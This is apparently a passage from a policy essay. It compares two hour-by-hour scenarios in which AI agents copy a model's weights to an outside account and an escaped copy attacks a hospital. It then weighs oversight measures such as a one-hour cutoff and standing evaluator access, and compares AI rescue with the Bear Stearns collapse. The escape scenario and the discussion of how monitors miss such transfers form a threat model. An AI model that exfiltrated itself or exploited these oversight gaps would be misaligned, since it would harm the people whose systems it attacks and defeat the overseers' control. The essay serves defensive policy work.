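| 1 | The engineer mistakes the transfer for a backup | Nothing |
| 4.4 | The agents finish the copy and start running it | Nothing |
| 10 | Security staff discover the transfer and call the cloud company | Nothing |
| 14 | The cloud company closes the account, but a second copy is already running elsewhere; the developer's lawyers see no injury that California's law would require it to report | Nothing |
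| 30 | The second copy disrupts a hospital's computers | A hospital is under attack from an unknown source |
| 82 | New York's 72-hour deadline passes, if its law covers the incident | The developer's first account of the transfer |

In the second version, a federal evaluator sees the developer's security alerts as they arrive. The developer must cut off any transfer of weights that nobody can explain within an hour. The agencies and the main cloud companies have rehearsed an emergency, so they know whom to call and who takes charge.

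| Hour | What happens | What officials know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The alert reaches the engineer and the evaluator | A transfer has begun |
| 1 | Neither can explain it, so the developer cuts the connection with less than a quarter of the weights copied | Where the data went, and what the model could do in its last assessment |
| 2 | The evaluator hands the case to the agency in charge of cyberattacks, which calls the cloud company | The same facts, now at both agencies |
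| 3 | The cloud company freezes the server and saves its records | The server holds no complete copy |
| 6 | The agencies search for other transfers and warn hospitals and banks | Which kinds of systems the model could attack |
| 24 | The agencies decide whether to end the alert | Whether they have found any other copy |

The second version fits the numbers better. If the connection were ten times as fast, the agents would finish copying in 27 minutes, within the one-hour limit. The evaluator might also misread the alert. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

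Most of the benefit comes from the one-hour rule, which a developer could adopt without government involvement. Standing access matters more once a copy has escaped. In the first version, the hospital's attackers remain unidentified for more than two days because the officials who hear from the hospital do not know about the transfer. With standing access and a rehearsed handover, those officials could connect the attack to the transfer within hours.

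### Where the comparison breaks down

Bear Stearns's liquidity pool was a daily figure in dollars, but dangerous capability in AI has no agreed unit. A model's score on a hacking test is the share of tasks it completed, and nobody knows how to convert that into an amount of likely damage. Mehta concedes that no accounting rule exists for checking such measures and that ratios borrowed from banking could create false assurance. In 2008, a precise number reassured people who should have been worried. These problems weaken the case for automatic triggers more than the case for access, because an official can learn a lot from reading what a model did in a test without reducing it to one number.

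A developer may also know less about its model than Bear Stearns's treasurer knew about the firm's cash. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as the company does. That would be enough for assessing cash, but evaluators of a new model might then share the company's ignorance. A rescuer would therefore need the right to run its own tests as well as to read the developer's. Even its own tests could miss a serious danger because, as Ziegler notes, the danger may appear only under a combination of conditions that no tester tried.

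The two cases differ most in what a rescuer can do after the failure. The Fed's first loan kept Bear Stearns going for a weekend. A similar loan could help an AI developer that had run out of cash, because it could pay debts with set amounts and due dates and keep the security staff at work. But a loan cannot bring back a model that has escaped and been copied. Officials can delete the copies they find, but cannot be sure they have found them all. They can still repair the systems that the model might attack, and they can start sooner if they knew before the escape what it could do.
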